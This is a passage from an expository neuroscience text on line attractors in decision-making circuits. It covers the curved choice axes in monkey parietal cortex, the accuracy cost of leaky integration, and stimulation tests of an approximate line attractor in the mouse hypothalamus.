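The decoded choice signal grew with time but hardly depended on stimulus strength. This seems to favour two end states over a graded running total, but the model codes choice as +1 or −1, and its separate terms for stimulus strength could absorb the graded part of such a total.

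### Choice axes that curve and turn

Recordings from parietal cortex raise a different problem. *Representational geometry of perceptual decisions in the monkey parietal cortex* (Okazawa, Hatch and colleagues, 2021) reports recordings from the lateral intraparietal area, which carries signals about decisions that monkeys report with their eyes. The monkeys judged the direction of moving dots in one task, the species of a pictured face (monkey or human) in another, and the expression of a pictured face (happy or sad) in a third.

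In each task, the population states for different stimulus strengths lay along a curve that ran from strong evidence for one target, through weak evidence, to strong evidence for the other. Position along the curve predicted the monkey's choice. Because the curve was bent, a second direction distinguished easy stimuli from difficult ones, but activity along that direction did not predict the monkey's choice or confidence. Monsalve-Mercado and Miller, in *The geometry of the neural state space of decisions*, also found more than one dimension in parietal recordings of single decisions. Fast and slow decisions followed different paths through a two-dimensional surface.

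The theory allows fixed points to lie along a curve, with the choice axis as the local tangent, provided that the selection vector gives evidence a similar weight all the way along. The curve that Okazawa and colleagues measured may not consist of fixed points, because the stimulus was still on when they measured it. An input that depends on the strength of the evidence but not its direction, like the one that Soldado-Magraner and colleagues inferred in prefrontal cortex, could bend the measured curve even if the attractor were straight.

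The two face tasks are more of a problem because they resemble a change of context. The monkeys applied two rules to the same pictures, and the axis for reading out the decision turned by about 19° (± 6°) between the tasks. A readout fitted to one task was substantially biased in the other. This comparison used only 28 neurons, but a separate analysis of 104 neurons recorded in only one task also indicated a difference. Okazawa and colleagues found similar curvature in two prefrontal areas, but only in the motion task, so they could not test whether a change of rule turns the axis in those areas.

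Pagan and colleagues extended their formula to allow for a turning axis. Since $s = \rho + s_\perp$ in each context, $\Delta s = \Delta\rho + \Delta s_\perp$. The difference between contexts in the effect of a pulse becomes

$$\Delta(s\cdot\mathbf{i}) = \bar{s}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i}_\parallel + \bar{s}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i}_\perp + \Delta s_\perp\cdot\bar{\mathbf{i}} + \Delta\rho\cdot\bar{\mathbf{i}}.$$

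"Parallel" and "orthogonal" input changes are now defined relative to the average of the two axes. The last term, line attractor modulation, is the part of selection that comes from turning the line. With four shares instead of three, the triangle of solutions becomes a tetrahedron.

Even a modest turn of the choice axis between contexts can matter. Suppose the dynamics are normal, so that $s = \rho$, and the input is $(0, 1)$ in both contexts. The choice axis is $(1, 0)$ when this input is irrelevant and turns by 19° to $(0.95, 0.33)$ when it is relevant. An irrelevant pulse then has no effect, and a relevant one moves the total by 0.33, a third of its length, so the turn alone selects the input. With the 1.6° average measured in the rats, the same pulse would move the total by only 0.03.

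In this example, the full difference between contexts appears immediately, even though the input never changes. A flat differential pulse response is therefore evidence of direct input modulation only if the choice axis stays fixed. The axis was stable enough in the rats and in the 2013 recordings, but the parietal results show that its stability needs checking in each area and task.

### How exact the line has to be

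A leak costs a decision-maker less accuracy than one might expect. If the total decays with a time constant $\tau$, evidence of age $t$ counts with weight $e^{-t/\tau}$. Discounting early evidence reduces the accumulated signal, but it reduces the accumulated noise too. For steady evidence with independent noise over a trial of length $T$, the signal-to-noise ratio relative to a perfect integrator is

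$$\sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{T}\tanh\frac{T}{2\tau}}.$$

For a 750-millisecond trial, this gives:

| Decay time $\tau$ | Earliest evidence remaining | Signal-to-noise ratio, relative to perfect integration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 74% | 99.6% |
| 1 s | 47% | 98% |
| 0.5 s | 22% | 92% |
| 0.2 s | 2% | 71% |

A decay time of a second gives almost the same accuracy as an exact line attractor. Noise added when the total is read out would make the difference larger, because a leaky total is also smaller, but accurate choices still aren't evidence that the line is exact. A brain or network rewarded only for correct answers would also gain little from a decay time much longer than a second.

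The selection vector also picked out the relevant input in the two 2013 variants that had drift or a saddle instead of a good line attractor. In the linear models fitted to the monkey recordings, the slowest modes had time constants of 1.2 to 5 seconds. If those fits are right, the leak along the slowest mode would reduce the signal-to-noise ratio by less than 2%.

Additional slow modes are a more serious problem. The linear fits contained many modes that last a few hundred milliseconds, which is too long for a brief transient and too short for permanent storage. If these modes influence the choice, a single product $s\cdot\mathbf{i}$ no longer summarises a pulse's effect at the end of the trial, and each mode needs its own left eigenvector.

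### Pushing a line attractor directly

Slow activity in a recording could come from slow input instead of a line attractor in the recorded area. Stimulation can help distinguish the two. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) used it in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* to study neurons in the mouse hypothalamus whose activity tracks the intensity of an aggressive state. Mice can't fight with their heads fixed under a microscope, so the researchers had them watch other mice fight, which engaged similar dynamics.

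They fitted a dynamical model to the activity of each mouse and found one slow dimension, which formed an approximate line attractor, and a faster one. After removing the other mice, they used light to activate five of the neurons that contributed most to one dimension or the other. Each pulse lasted 2 seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

The effects of pulses to the slow-dimension neurons added up. After each pulse, activity decayed slowly but stayed above its previous level, until the effect saturated after the third pulse. Pulses to the fast-dimension neurons pushed activity off the line, and it returned close to where it had been. When the researchers moved the state along the line and then pushed it off, it returned to the new position rather than the original baseline. This is the strongest part of the test because it shows that the state can return to more than one position. Activating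 randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither dimension produced no such movement.

The line was still only approximate. The measured time constants ranged from about 50 to 200 seconds, so a stored total would lose between 10 and 33% over a 20-second interval. Relative to the interval, that leak is similar to a 2.5-second time constant in the dots task. Mice with stronger functional connections among the slow-dimension neurons had longer time constants ($r^2 = 0.87$ in eight mice), which supports the idea that the local network stores the total. The researchers' models needed slow chemical signalling, lasting around 20 seconds, to reproduce the results, so a decision that takes less than a second would presumably need a different mechanism.

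A line attractor found in one behavioural state may also be absent in another. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (2024) reports an approximate line attractor in female mice that appears and disappears with the oestrus cycle.

A comparable test in prefrontal cortex would need to be much faster, since a single hypothalamic pulse lasted longer than the whole dots stimulus. The experimenter would need to record many neurons at once, identify the choice axis, and briefly push activity along it while no evidence was arriving. If the network has a line attractor, the displacement should persist for most of a second, from several starting positions and in both contexts. If it persisted at only two positions, the network would be storing a choice rather than a graded total.

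An experimenter would have to interpret pushes off the axis differently than in the hypothalamus, because activity in a non-normal network may not return to its starting point even if the line attractor is perfect. A push $p$ should leave the activity displaced by $s\cdot p$ along the line, so repeating the same pushes in both contexts would test the line attractor and also measure the selection vector. The experimenter would also have to rule out that a loop through another area sustains the activity before concluding that prefrontal cortex itself stores the total.
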